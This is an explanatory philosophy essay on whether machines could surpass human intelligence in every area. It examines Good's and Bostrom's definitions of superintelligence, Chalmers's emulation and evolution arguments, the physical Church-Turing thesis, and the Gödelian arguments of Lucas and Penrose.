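# Can machines surpass human intelligence in all areas? The metaphysical and the epistemological case, for and against

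## What is being claimed, and how does a metaphysical claim differ from an epistemological one?

Whether machines can surpass human intelligence in all areas is a question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. One influential answer is that nothing in the nature of minds or machines stops a machine from being better than people at everything, but people may never get such a machine because of limits on what someone can know. The first part of this answer is metaphysical, meaning that it is about what can exist given the nature of minds, machines and physical law, regardless of what anyone knows. The second part relies on an epistemological limit, which is a limit on what someone can know or find out.

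The neuroscientist Christof Koch makes both a metaphysical and an epistemological claim in a short article, *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015). He sees no discernible principle that would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. He also finds it embarrassing that researchers do not understand what they mean by "intelligence", and thinks this makes every forecast very uncertain, though he was still fairly hopeful. The cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues start from the same point but reach a much bleaker conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and argue that building a human-level system by machine learning is "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

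### Superintelligence, and the readings of "in all areas"

The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the term that became common, "superintelligence", and defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill in dealing with people among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His definition covers digital computers, networks of computers and cultured brain tissue, and leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious.

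Good wrote "all" and Bostrom wrote "practically every". If people stay ahead of machines in even one area, a claim about all areas is false, but a machine could still meet Bostrom's definition.

The phrase "in all areas" is also ambiguous about whether a single machine must surpass humans in every area. If one machine beats every human at chess, another at translation, another at predicting the shapes of proteins, and so on, then every area has a machine that does better than people, but there may be no machine that does better in all of them. If B(m, a) stands for "machine m does better than the best human in area a", the weaker claim is ∀a ∃m B(m, a) and the stronger one is ∃m ∀a B(m, a). Good and Bostrom both have a single machine or intellect in mind. Combining the specialists into one machine would require something that recognises which specialist a task calls for, and many tasks call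 for several at once. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of a person who plays chess, works out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later uses the episode in a novel.

The claim also depends on whom the machine has to outperform. Good compares it with any man and Bostrom with the best brains. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), an article on moral philosophy and advanced AI, requires it to outperform 100% of humans. All three compare the machine with individuals. Bostrom grants that a scientific community can do things that none of its members can do, but he does not count it as a superintelligence because it is not an intellect and nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. So a machine could outperform every living physicist and still discover less than physicists do together.

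Good's best-known inference has this problem. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. But people design machines in groups. In 1998 Bostrom put the number of engineers working on a new chip at about 400, and outperforming any one of them is easier than outperforming the whole team. Perhaps 400 copies of the machine could outperform the team, but Good's argument would need that as an additional premise.

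An essay in the online magazine The Hinternet shows that a claim about machine ability can refer to what a machine can already do or to what it can learn to do. Its author had argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence) is impossible if it means a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. After readers objected, the author conceded that AGI's defenders mean a system that can *learn* to perform any such task. Such a system need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, as long as it can learn the language when it encounters it. On this reading, a machine surpasses people if it learns better than the best human learners, regardless of what it can already do.

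"Better" can also mean several things. Koch reports that Bostrom, in his later book *Superintelligence*, considers intellects that are better in quality, intellects that work as a collective, and intellects that are only quicker. Koch's example of a quicker intellect is a machine that arrives at general relativity within an hour, where Einstein took a decade. Such a machine would reach every result sooner than Einstein, but it might never have a thought that was beyond him.

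Finally, a machine might give better answers without understanding more. The physicist David Deutsch (2012) cites research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for. He thinks people are different because they can create new explanations, and that a program without this ability would not be an AGI, however useful it was. Someone who cares only about results will find this standard too demanding, unless the lack of understanding leads to a wrong answer.

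The plainest version of the claim is that one machine performs better than the best individual humans in every intellectual domain. Stronger versions compare the machine with the whole scientific community, or require understanding as well as performance.

### Logical, physical and practical possibility

Something can be possible logically, physically or in practice. An egg that is raw throughout and hard-boiled throughout at the same time is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. An egg that crosses the kitchen faster than light is logically possible, because the description contains no contradiction, but physically impossible, because it would break the laws of physics. Restoring the yolk of a beaten egg exactly as it was is physically possible, because the laws of motion allow the molecules to travel back along their paths. It is impossible in practice, because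 nobody can find out where each molecule was or steer each one back.

Something is "possible in principle" if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. It is "obtainable in practice" if people with finite data, time, computing power and understanding can reach it. Everything people can obtain is possible in principle, but some things that are possible in principle can't be obtained. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor on this point: "possible in principle bakes no bread". Fodor remarked that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

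Practical attainability also depends on who is trying and how. A hen that eats the beaten egg may lay a fresh one the next day without knowing anything about molecules. The new egg is not the same egg, but for most purposes the difference hardly matters. Anyone who claims that superintelligence is out of reach therefore has to specify for whom, by what method, and how exactly the machine must copy human thought.

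*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of long-term technological prediction, notes that some sceptics regard intelligence as biological by nature, which would make "artificial intelligence" a misnomer. On this view, machine intelligence is logically impossible, but only because of how the word "intelligence" is defined. The definition leaves open whether a machine could do everything that people now do by being intelligent.

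### Minds and computation

The usual arguments that such a machine is possible in principle draw on a few ideas about minds and computers. Physicalism is the view that physical facts fix everything about the mind, so two people alike in every physical respect, surroundings included, would be alike in every thought. Functionalism is the view that a state is mental because of what it does, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury normally causes and that causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. If a state in a silicon chip played that whole role, it would be pain too. One can accept physicalism and reject functionalism, for instance by holding that thought needs the chemistry of living cells as digestion needs enzymes.

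Computation is the transformation of symbols by rules that leave nothing to judgement. Alan Turing gave the idea an exact form in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move, and which state comes next. Turing showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can produce the same output as any other when given that machine's description and input on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a finite memory, which is why it can run any program that fits in its memory.

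Matthew Fox (2024) sets out two theses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. The first, the Church-Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a clerk could work out by rote with pen and paper. The second, the physical version, is that a Turing machine can compute every function that any physical system can calculate by its natural evolution. Fox supports the physical version by arguing that quantum mechanics, as far as anyone knows, underlies everything in the universe, that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that a classical computer can simulate a quantum computer, though the resources needed may grow exponentially. Neither thesis has a proof, and Turing described the first as "between a theorem and a definition".

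Deutsch concludes from the universality of computation that AGI must be possible, because some program could emulate anything that physical objects, including brains, do, at any level of detail. The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by way of brain emulation and evolution. Deutsch's condition is that the computer has enough time and memory. If the time or memory needed grows exponentially, it may exceed what the universe can supply, and the emulation would then be possible in principle but not in practice.

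### Limits on the builders, the machine and the judges

Epistemological limits differ in whose knowledge they concern.

The builders may be unable to find out what they need to know. Good thought that people would have to learn more about how the brain or thinking works before they could design an ultraintelligent machine. But he added that they might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, because an artificial neural network with well-chosen parameters could learn from experience, by reward, punishment and instruction, rather as a child does. Deutsch holds that builders instead lack a philosophical idea, an account of how minds create new explanations, and that a machine for turning experiences and rewards into ideas is based on a mistaken view of knowledge. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that the necessary models "cannot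 be obtained".

Good's hope about learning resembles what developers now do with large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the network on one passage after another. At each point the network gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the error is −log *p*, which with natural logarithms is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its output, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming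 where software can check the result. Developers choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, and its developers may understand little of how it works.

A machine may be unable to know certain things, however well it is built. The sociologist Harry Collins, for example, ties much of human knowledge to taking part in the life of a community. Such limits bear on the question only if they apply to machines but not to people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, lists limits that would apply to a superintelligence: incomplete knowledge, measurements of finite precision, and questions that no computation can answer. Humans have all of these limits too, so none of them is a reason to expect a machine to fall short of humans. The study adds that it is not easy to predict from such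 a list whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing.

Lastly, the judges may be unable to tell. *Making AI Inevitable* asks both whether non-biological intelligence is possible and whether anyone could know it had arrived. The study doubts that quantitative measures alone could supply the evidence, since computers already far exceed people in simple but calculation-heavy work that few would call intelligent. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) claims to prove that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, that is, without ever passing a machine that lacks it or failing one that has it. Such proofs usually rely on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether the function they compute has a given non-trivial property. Fox argued in 2024 that the theorem does not in general carry over to the traits of machines, so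 deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent need not be logically impossible. In any case, undecidability in this sense only rules out a procedure that is right about every possible machine, so people might still be able to decide whether a particular machine is intelligent.

An argument about one of these parties does not carry over to the others, or to what can exist. People brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone understood yeast, so the builders' ignorance does not prove that they will fail, let alone that such a machine is impossible. A machine could surpass its judges without their being able to confirm it, or pass every test they devise and still lack knowledge that the tests did not cover. A proof that some program would do the job does not supply the program. The exception is an argument that such a machine cannot exist, which, if sound, also shows that nobody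 can build one.

### Who holds which position

Superhuman machine intelligence could be possible in principle and attainable in practice, possible but unattainable, or impossible and therefore unattainable. The fourth combination, impossible but attainable, contradicts itself. The philosopher John Lucas defended the third position, arguing from 1961 on that no machine can equal the human mind. He based his argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in logic.

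| | Attainable in practice | Unattainable in practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Possible in principle** | Bostrom | van Rooij and colleagues (by machine learning) |
| **Impossible in principle** | nobody | Lucas |

Bostrom gave reasons in 1998 to expect superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human brains run an algorithm, so they accept that an algorithm with human-like behaviour exists. But they deny that any engineer could find one in a feasible amount of time by learning from examples of human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) argues that they have not proved this.

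Landgrebe and Smith are harder to place. They call AGI mathematically impossible, which suggests the bottom row, but they don't believe that any part of the mind is non-physical or claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable once known. William Rapaport's reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, would move them up a row, because he thinks they have shown at most a practical impossibility, and only for the mathematics now in use.

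## Why think a machine could match the human mind in principle?

Philosophers who think a machine could surpass people usually argue first that a machine could equal them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers two arguments for this, one from the possibility of copying a brain and one from evolution. He calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His arguments for AI are meant to show that a machine could match an average person, which is a much weaker claim than that it could beat the best people in every intellectual domain.

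### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a chess player does not have to make the very move that she would make next Tuesday, as long as it plays the way she plays. The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
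3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Chalmers concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. A steam engine is also a machine in this sense but not a computer, so the first premise, that the brain is a machine, leaves open whether a computer could do what a brain does. Anyone who rejects the premise has to hold that something other than lawful mechanism influences the neurons, usually a non-physical mind of the kind Descartes believed in. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness,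 but he finds little evidence that a non-physical mind steers the brain. He adds that engineers might be able to emulate even that sort of influence, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

The second premise combines a claim about what is possible in principle with one about what we can achieve in practice. In its support, Chalmers argues that one can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that anyone who does this for all the processes in a machine has emulated the machine. He also points out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. Only the first reason bears on what is possible in principle. For the metaphysical case, we can weaken the premise to "it is possible to emulate the brain", and the conclusion then becomes "AI is possible", without a date.

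Chalmers supports the third premise partly by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and that any physical output of a system counts as behaviour. This sets aside rather than answers the objection that an emulation might produce all the right outputs without understanding anything, which is the point of John Searle's Chinese room argument. The stipulation still suits anyone who mainly wants to know what a machine could do. Searle, one of the best-known critics of machine thought, accepts the part of the argument that concerns performance. He agrees that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and denies only that running a program is enough for having a mind.

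Other critics deny that a computer could emulate human thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer. If the brain uses such processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. A machine could then still match the human mind, but even the largest data centre might not, and nobody knows how to design a device that would.

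Chalmers qualifies his prediction with the phrase "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban on the research. He doesn't count everything that would prevent the outcome as a defeater, because that would make the prediction nearly trivial.

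Chalmers does not count ignorance as a defeater. If nobody ever learns how to emulate a brain, people lack the capacity to do it, and his second premise is false. He allows that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance, which is a defeater, or as a lack of capacity. Someone who thinks an emulation would need more computing power than anyone will ever have may therefore be rejecting his argument, or accepting it and predicting a defeater.

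### The argument from evolution

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight of its own. Chalmers infers that people, who can plan, should in principle be able to produce such intelligence much faster.

One might object that evolution had help from a superintelligent designer or a non-mechanical process. Chalmers answers by rewriting the premises to say that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks evolution had such help must then deny this claim, while those who accept it will find it harder to explain why people could not do the same.

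He also considers the reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history, or an enormous amount of luck, to produce intelligence. Luck is difficult to rule out from observation, because people could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced people. If it happened on one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still observe one success in one attempt. The history of life on Earth is therefore poor evidence about how hard it is to produce intelligence, or how soon anyone could repeat it. But one lucky success is enough to show that matter organised by a mindless process can be intelligent.

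The fact that evolution produced human intelligence doesn't show that every kind of matter can support it, because evolution worked with living cells. An engineer who assembled a human body molecule by molecule would have made an artefact with human intelligence, and a physicalist can hardly deny that this is possible in principle. But most people who ask about intelligent machines have computers in mind, and the argument needs another premise to extend from cells to computers.

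### From pencil and paper to every physical system

Many people think that premise is the Church-Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can compute whatever a clerk could work out by rote. Alonzo Church and Turing proposed it independently in the 1930s. Logicians call such a rote procedure an effective method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, and anyone who follows them without error gets the result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle follow them with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. Long division meets all four conditions.

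There is good evidence for the Church-Turing thesis. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, every effectively calculable function that anyone has investigated has turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Logicians have also tried to define effective calculation in many different ways, and each definition has picked out the same class of functions. Turing himself argued from how a human clerk calculates. The clerk can recognise only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited stretch of paper at a glance, and be in only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a machine with a tape can copy every step of the calculation.

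But nobody has shown that a brain does only what this clerk could work out by rote. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy gave the name Thesis M to the separate claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever any machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a common argument for this wider claim is arguably a fallacy. The agreement between the definitions is evidence about what people can compute by rote, but it does not settle whether some machine could do more. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of strong AI often invoke the Church-Turing thesis as if it gave them a mathematical proof, which it does not. Gualtiero Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, also distinguishes the mathematical thesis from the physical one, and defends only a modest version of the physical thesis.

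Logic alone can't establish the wider claim. One can number the possible programs (first program, second program and so on), but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers, so most real numbers have no program that prints their digits. One can even describe a machine that would compute more than Turing's. An accelerating Turing machine would take one second over its first step and half as long over each step as over the one before. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could run any program and report after two seconds whether the program would ever have stopped, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for all programs. The description contains no contradiction, and the obstacle to building such a machine is physical.

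Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned the wider claim into an explicit principle of physics, which says that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate any finite system that could physically exist. A computer perfectly simulates a system if it has a program that makes the two impossible to tell apart, so that when both are set up in corresponding ways, any experiment gives each result with the same probability on either one. Working by "finite means" requires that only a finite part of the computer changes in any one step, and that every step lasts at least some fixed minimum time. The second requirement excludes the accelerating machine.

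With this principle, the argument from physicalism to computers is short:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. So a universal computer can simulate the brain.

Physicalism supports only the first line. The second line is needed to get from "the brain is physical" to "a computer can do what the brain does". Someone could accept that the brain is entirely physical and still reject the conclusion, by holding that some physical processes are beyond any computer.

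The second line is a conjecture about physics. It is not a theorem, and some physical theories contradict it. In classical physics a pendulum can start at any of a continuous range of angles, and there are more such angles than there are finite inputs for a Turing machine, so the machine cannot simulate the pendulum perfectly. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, and argued that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with a finite number of distinguishable states. (It can't compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.)

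Whether real systems have only finitely many distinguishable states is a question for physics. Deutsch cites a result from the theory of black holes that a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) such states, where c is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, big enough to hold a brain, the limit is about e raised to the power 10⁶⁸. That number is finite, as the principle requires, but it is useless as a guide to building anything.

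Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could directly refute either, but if a theory that contradicted the principle survived its own tests, physicists would have to give the principle up. He thought physicists' limited knowledge supported the principle, but he left its truth open until they understood the universe better. The basic rules of quantum mechanics don't settle whether it is true. They require a closed system to evolve reversibly and to conserve total probability, but some conceivable evolutions that meet both requirements would give answers that no Turing machine can compute. Landgrebe and Smith stress that the principle is unproven, and add that even if it were true, nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for a brain.

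The argument for emulation probably doesn't need the whole principle. Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, and brains are warm and noisy. Thermal motion constantly disturbs the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so a person could hardly rely on a skill that depended on the thirtieth decimal place of that voltage. A simulation somewhat more precise than the noise, with random numbers in place of the noise, should then behave much as the brain does. The argument therefore needs only the premise that no human ability depends on a physical process that a computer cannot approximate. Penrose would deny even that, but it is a much weaker premise than a claim about every finite system in the universe.

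### Does the material matter?

A computer simulation of a brain runs on chips instead of cells. Many philosophers think this need not matter, because systems made of different materials can be in the same mental state. They call this idea multiple realizability. Functionalists have an obvious reason to believe in it, because they define a mental state by what it does.

Some abilities are clearly multiply realizable. A clerk, a mechanical adding machine and a pocket calculator can all add 17 and 25. For thought in general, philosophers rely more on thought experiments. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes one in which extraterrestrials impress people with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to have a mixture of gases instead of brains. It would be odd to conclude from this discovery that they had never had a thought.

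The example shows that most people would judge the visitors by what they do. The story assumes, but does not show, that a mixture of gases could write poetry. Even if one unusual material worked, that would not prove that silicon would, just as building bridges of stone, steel and rope does not prove that one could be built of water.

A second thought experiment gradually replaces the material of a human brain. In lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, a woman called Maria has one neuron replaced by a silicon device that functions the same way. It seems she would not notice. A second replacement seems no different, and the process continues until no neurons remain. The slides use the case to discuss whether the result would still be Maria, and Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats gradual replacement as one way people might leave their biology behind. The case also bears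 on whether the result would be as intelligent as Maria.

The argument is very strong as a claim about behaviour, if one grants that such devices are possible. If each device sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces whenever it receives the same inputs, the neighbouring cells receive what they would have received anyway. They therefore respond as they would have, and so on out to the muscles of the hand and tongue. After the last replacement, Maria has a silicon brain and still talks, calculates and argues as before. This reasoning doesn't depend on anyone's intuition about what she would notice.

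The intuition is unreliable in any case. A man can lose one hair without noticing, but if he keeps losing them one at a time, he ends up bald. Similarly, if each device were slightly inaccurate, each replacement might make no noticeable difference, but roughly 86 billion of them could still ruin her mind.

The argument depends on whether accurate devices are possible, which the thought experiment assumes. Besides passing electrical signals, neurons release and absorb chemicals, respond to hormones, and grow and lose connections. A device would have to reproduce whichever of these affect behaviour, and whether it could is again a question about physics. The thought experiment therefore can't replace the premise about simulation, but it does reduce the problem from a whole brain to a single cell. If devices could imitate everything that each neuron does, then together they could produce any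 behaviour that the whole brain produces.

The story has two further limits. If Maria's behaviour stays the same, she will report that nothing has changed, whether or not her experience has faded, so her report can't show whether a silicon brain is conscious. The devices also copy a brain that has already learned to speak, read and get on with people. Even if the experiment succeeded, it would not show that anyone could give a machine those abilities without copying an adult human brain.

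### Has anyone proved that thinking is not computable?

Rapaport asks what it would take to show that a computer cannot match human intelligence. He treats AI research as an inquiry into how much of cognition a computer can carry out. He argues that what is computable is a matter for logic and mathematics, so only a proof in one of those fields could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no proposed proof has won general acceptance. He claims only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI won't succeed, not that it will, and he leaves physical limits aside.

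His standard for general acceptance is the proof about the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program, D, that takes a program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do, so H is wrong about D and no such program can exist.

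This result counts against AI only if people can do what H cannot, and there is little sign that they can. Consider a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Christian Goldbach raised the underlying question in 1742, and for more than two centuries no mathematician could say whether the program would stop. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem is a more ambitious attempt to show that human minds exceed every machine of this kind, but it has not won general acceptance.

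Even if Rapaport is right about all this, the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not prove that it is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the early history of computability. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann expected that someone would find a systematic method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. There was no known logical or mathematical reason to think they were wrong, but in 1936 Church and Turing each showed that no such method can exist.

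Capable people have looked for a proof that minds exceed computers since at least 1961, and their failure to find one should count as some evidence that minds do not. How much it counts depends on how likely they were to succeed if minds did exceed computers. A proof that cognition is not computable would need an exact definition of cognition, which nobody has, so logicians might have failed even if thinking does include a non-computable process. A proof that cognition *is* computable would need such a definition too.

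It is also doubtful that mathematics alone would settle whether cognition is computable. Only a proof can show that a particular function is not computable, but whether any brain computes that function is an empirical question. Deutsch describes how the evidence might look. A well-tested physical theory might imply that a certain device can tell which programs stop. Scientists could check the device against an ordinary computer that ran the programs one after another, and they would reject the theory if the computer's results ever contradicted the device's. If neuroscientists found such a process in neurons, they would have good reason to think that cognition is not wholly computable. Nobody has found one, so Rapaport's modest conclusion stands, but his argument does not rule out such a discovery.

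### Parity with whom

An emulation of one person's brain matches only that person's abilities. Emulating the physicist Marie Curie would give a machine as good at physics as she was, and emulating Srinivasa Ramanujan would give one as good at number theory as he was. If this worked for everyone, then for each intellectual domain there could be a machine equal to the best human in it. This would not show that a single machine could equal the best humans in every domain, because no human is the best at everything, so there is no such brain to copy.

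The arguments show that no known barrier in logic or physics prevents a machine from behaving as intelligently as any given person. This conclusion assumes that the brain is a lawful mechanism and, if the machine is to be a computer, that human abilities do not need a physical process that computers cannot approximate. Both assumptions fit what scientists know, but neither is proven. The arguments do not establish how to build such a machine, whether anyone will ever know enough to do it, or whether any intelligence above the human level is possible.

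## Which arguments say that no machine could, whatever we learn?

Anyone who argues that no machine could match the human mind, whatever we learn about brains or computers, has to identify something that people can do and no machine could, however it was built. John Lucas thought he had found it in arithmetic, and the philosopher James Ross thought he had found it in following a rule. Two other well-known arguments apply only to machines that run programs. John Searle argues that running a program is never enough to understand a language, and Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that no algorithm can find new uses for objects as living things do.

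### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. With his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that for every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove.

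Gödel gave every formula, and every sequence of formulas, a code number. "This sequence is a proof of that formula" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which the system can check by arithmetic. He constructed a sentence, G, which states that no number is the code of a proof of the sentence with code number g. Since g is the code number of G itself, G in effect states that it has no proof in the system. If the system did prove G, that proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by arithmetic that it was a proof of G. The system would then also prove that G is false. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

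Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. One can write these down as the rules and axioms of a formal system, and the machine can produce as true only what that system proves.
2. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce as true.
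3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning applies to every other machine.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but this would create a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever. Lucas correctly replies that some finite rule would have to generate all these additions, and that the system with this rule built in has a Gödel sentence too.

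Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, and that another machine could have answered the question. Lucas answers that a model of the mind has to be one particular machine. He wants to show that minds and machines are different. He grants that machines are superior in some respects, and calls the question they cannot answer "rather niggling".

Given this concession, the argument could at most count against the claim that a single machine does better than people in every area. It does not count against the claim that in each area some machine does better, because for every Gödel sentence there is some machine that proves it. A machine that surpassed everyone in physics, law, poetry and most of mathematics, but could not prove its own Gödel sentence, would still be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

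### Can people know that they are consistent?

The theorem shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too. If it could also prove that its system is consistent, it could prove G, which no consistent system can do. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that the machine's system is consistent, and step 3 assumes this.

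It is hard to know that a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so that sentence is false. Anyone who had applied Lucas's reasoning to Frege's system before Russell's discovery would have wrongly concluded that its Gödel sentence was true.

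The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people might be machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people try to correct their contradictions when they notice them. He also held that thought is possible only if people assume they are consistent. Neither reply is enough. A contradiction might lie so deep in someone's beliefs that they never draw an absurd conclusion from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that people might have to assume they are consistent and still be wrong.

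The human habit of correcting mistakes raises another difficulty. Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrected itself. Putnam (1995) disagrees in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, his review of a book that revived Lucas's argument. He says that a program simulating mathematicians who sometimes change their minds must be able to withdraw its own conclusions, and that the theorem does not apply to such programs. The theorem requires a mechanical procedure that lists everything the system proves. A program that can withdraw what it has printed can still run on an ordinary computer, but its printout is not a list of its final conclusions, because it might later withdraw any of them.

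Paul Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an article that first appeared in 1967, grants for the sake of argument that people can prove only truths. He then shows that three claims about a person and a machine can't all be correct:

- The person can prove that the machine's system includes basic arithmetic.
- The person can prove that he is able to prove everything the machine proves.
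- The machine can prove everything that follows logically from what the person can prove.

Lucas would reject the claim about what the machine can prove. But one could just as well keep that claim and reject one of the claims about what the person can prove. The person might then be a Turing machine whose program is too complicated for him to discover. Someone has to know a machine's program to write down its Gödel sentence, and watching the machine's output alone doesn't reveal the program. Benacerraf concludes that if he is a machine, he can't follow Socrates' instruction to know himself.

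Lucas later replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated system. Perhaps they could, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent. If Benacerraf is right, Gödel's theorem supports only an epistemological limit, on what people can know about a machine that equals them in mathematics, and leaves open the metaphysical question of whether such a machine could exist.

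### Penrose's version and Gödel's own conclusion

Roger Penrose defended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book, he concludes that mathematicians don't establish truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. Putnam accepts this on certain assumptions he finds reasonable, but points out that an algorithm could be sound without anyone being able to know it. He imagines a program as long as the New York telephone book. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand and programs too long to write down, but had overlooked programs that people can write down and can't understand. Large language models are a real example.

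In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman questions how mathematicians could know that their methods are sound. Penrose believes they understand what their axioms are about and can see that the axioms are true, from elementary arithmetic up to the theory of infinite sets. This relies on Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Feferman says few philosophers of mathematics accept it, and he quotes Gödel, its most famous defender, who wrote in the 1930s that a Platonism of this kind "cannot satisfy any critical mind". Feferman adds that logicians can support a system's consistency without Platonism, by showing that it is consistent if some more trustworthy system is.

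Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because he thinks mathematicians arrive at proofs through insight and rough-and-ready reasoning. He considers it ridiculous to suppose that they search mechanically through all possible proofs. But he doesn't think Gödel's theorem strengthens the case against such a model.

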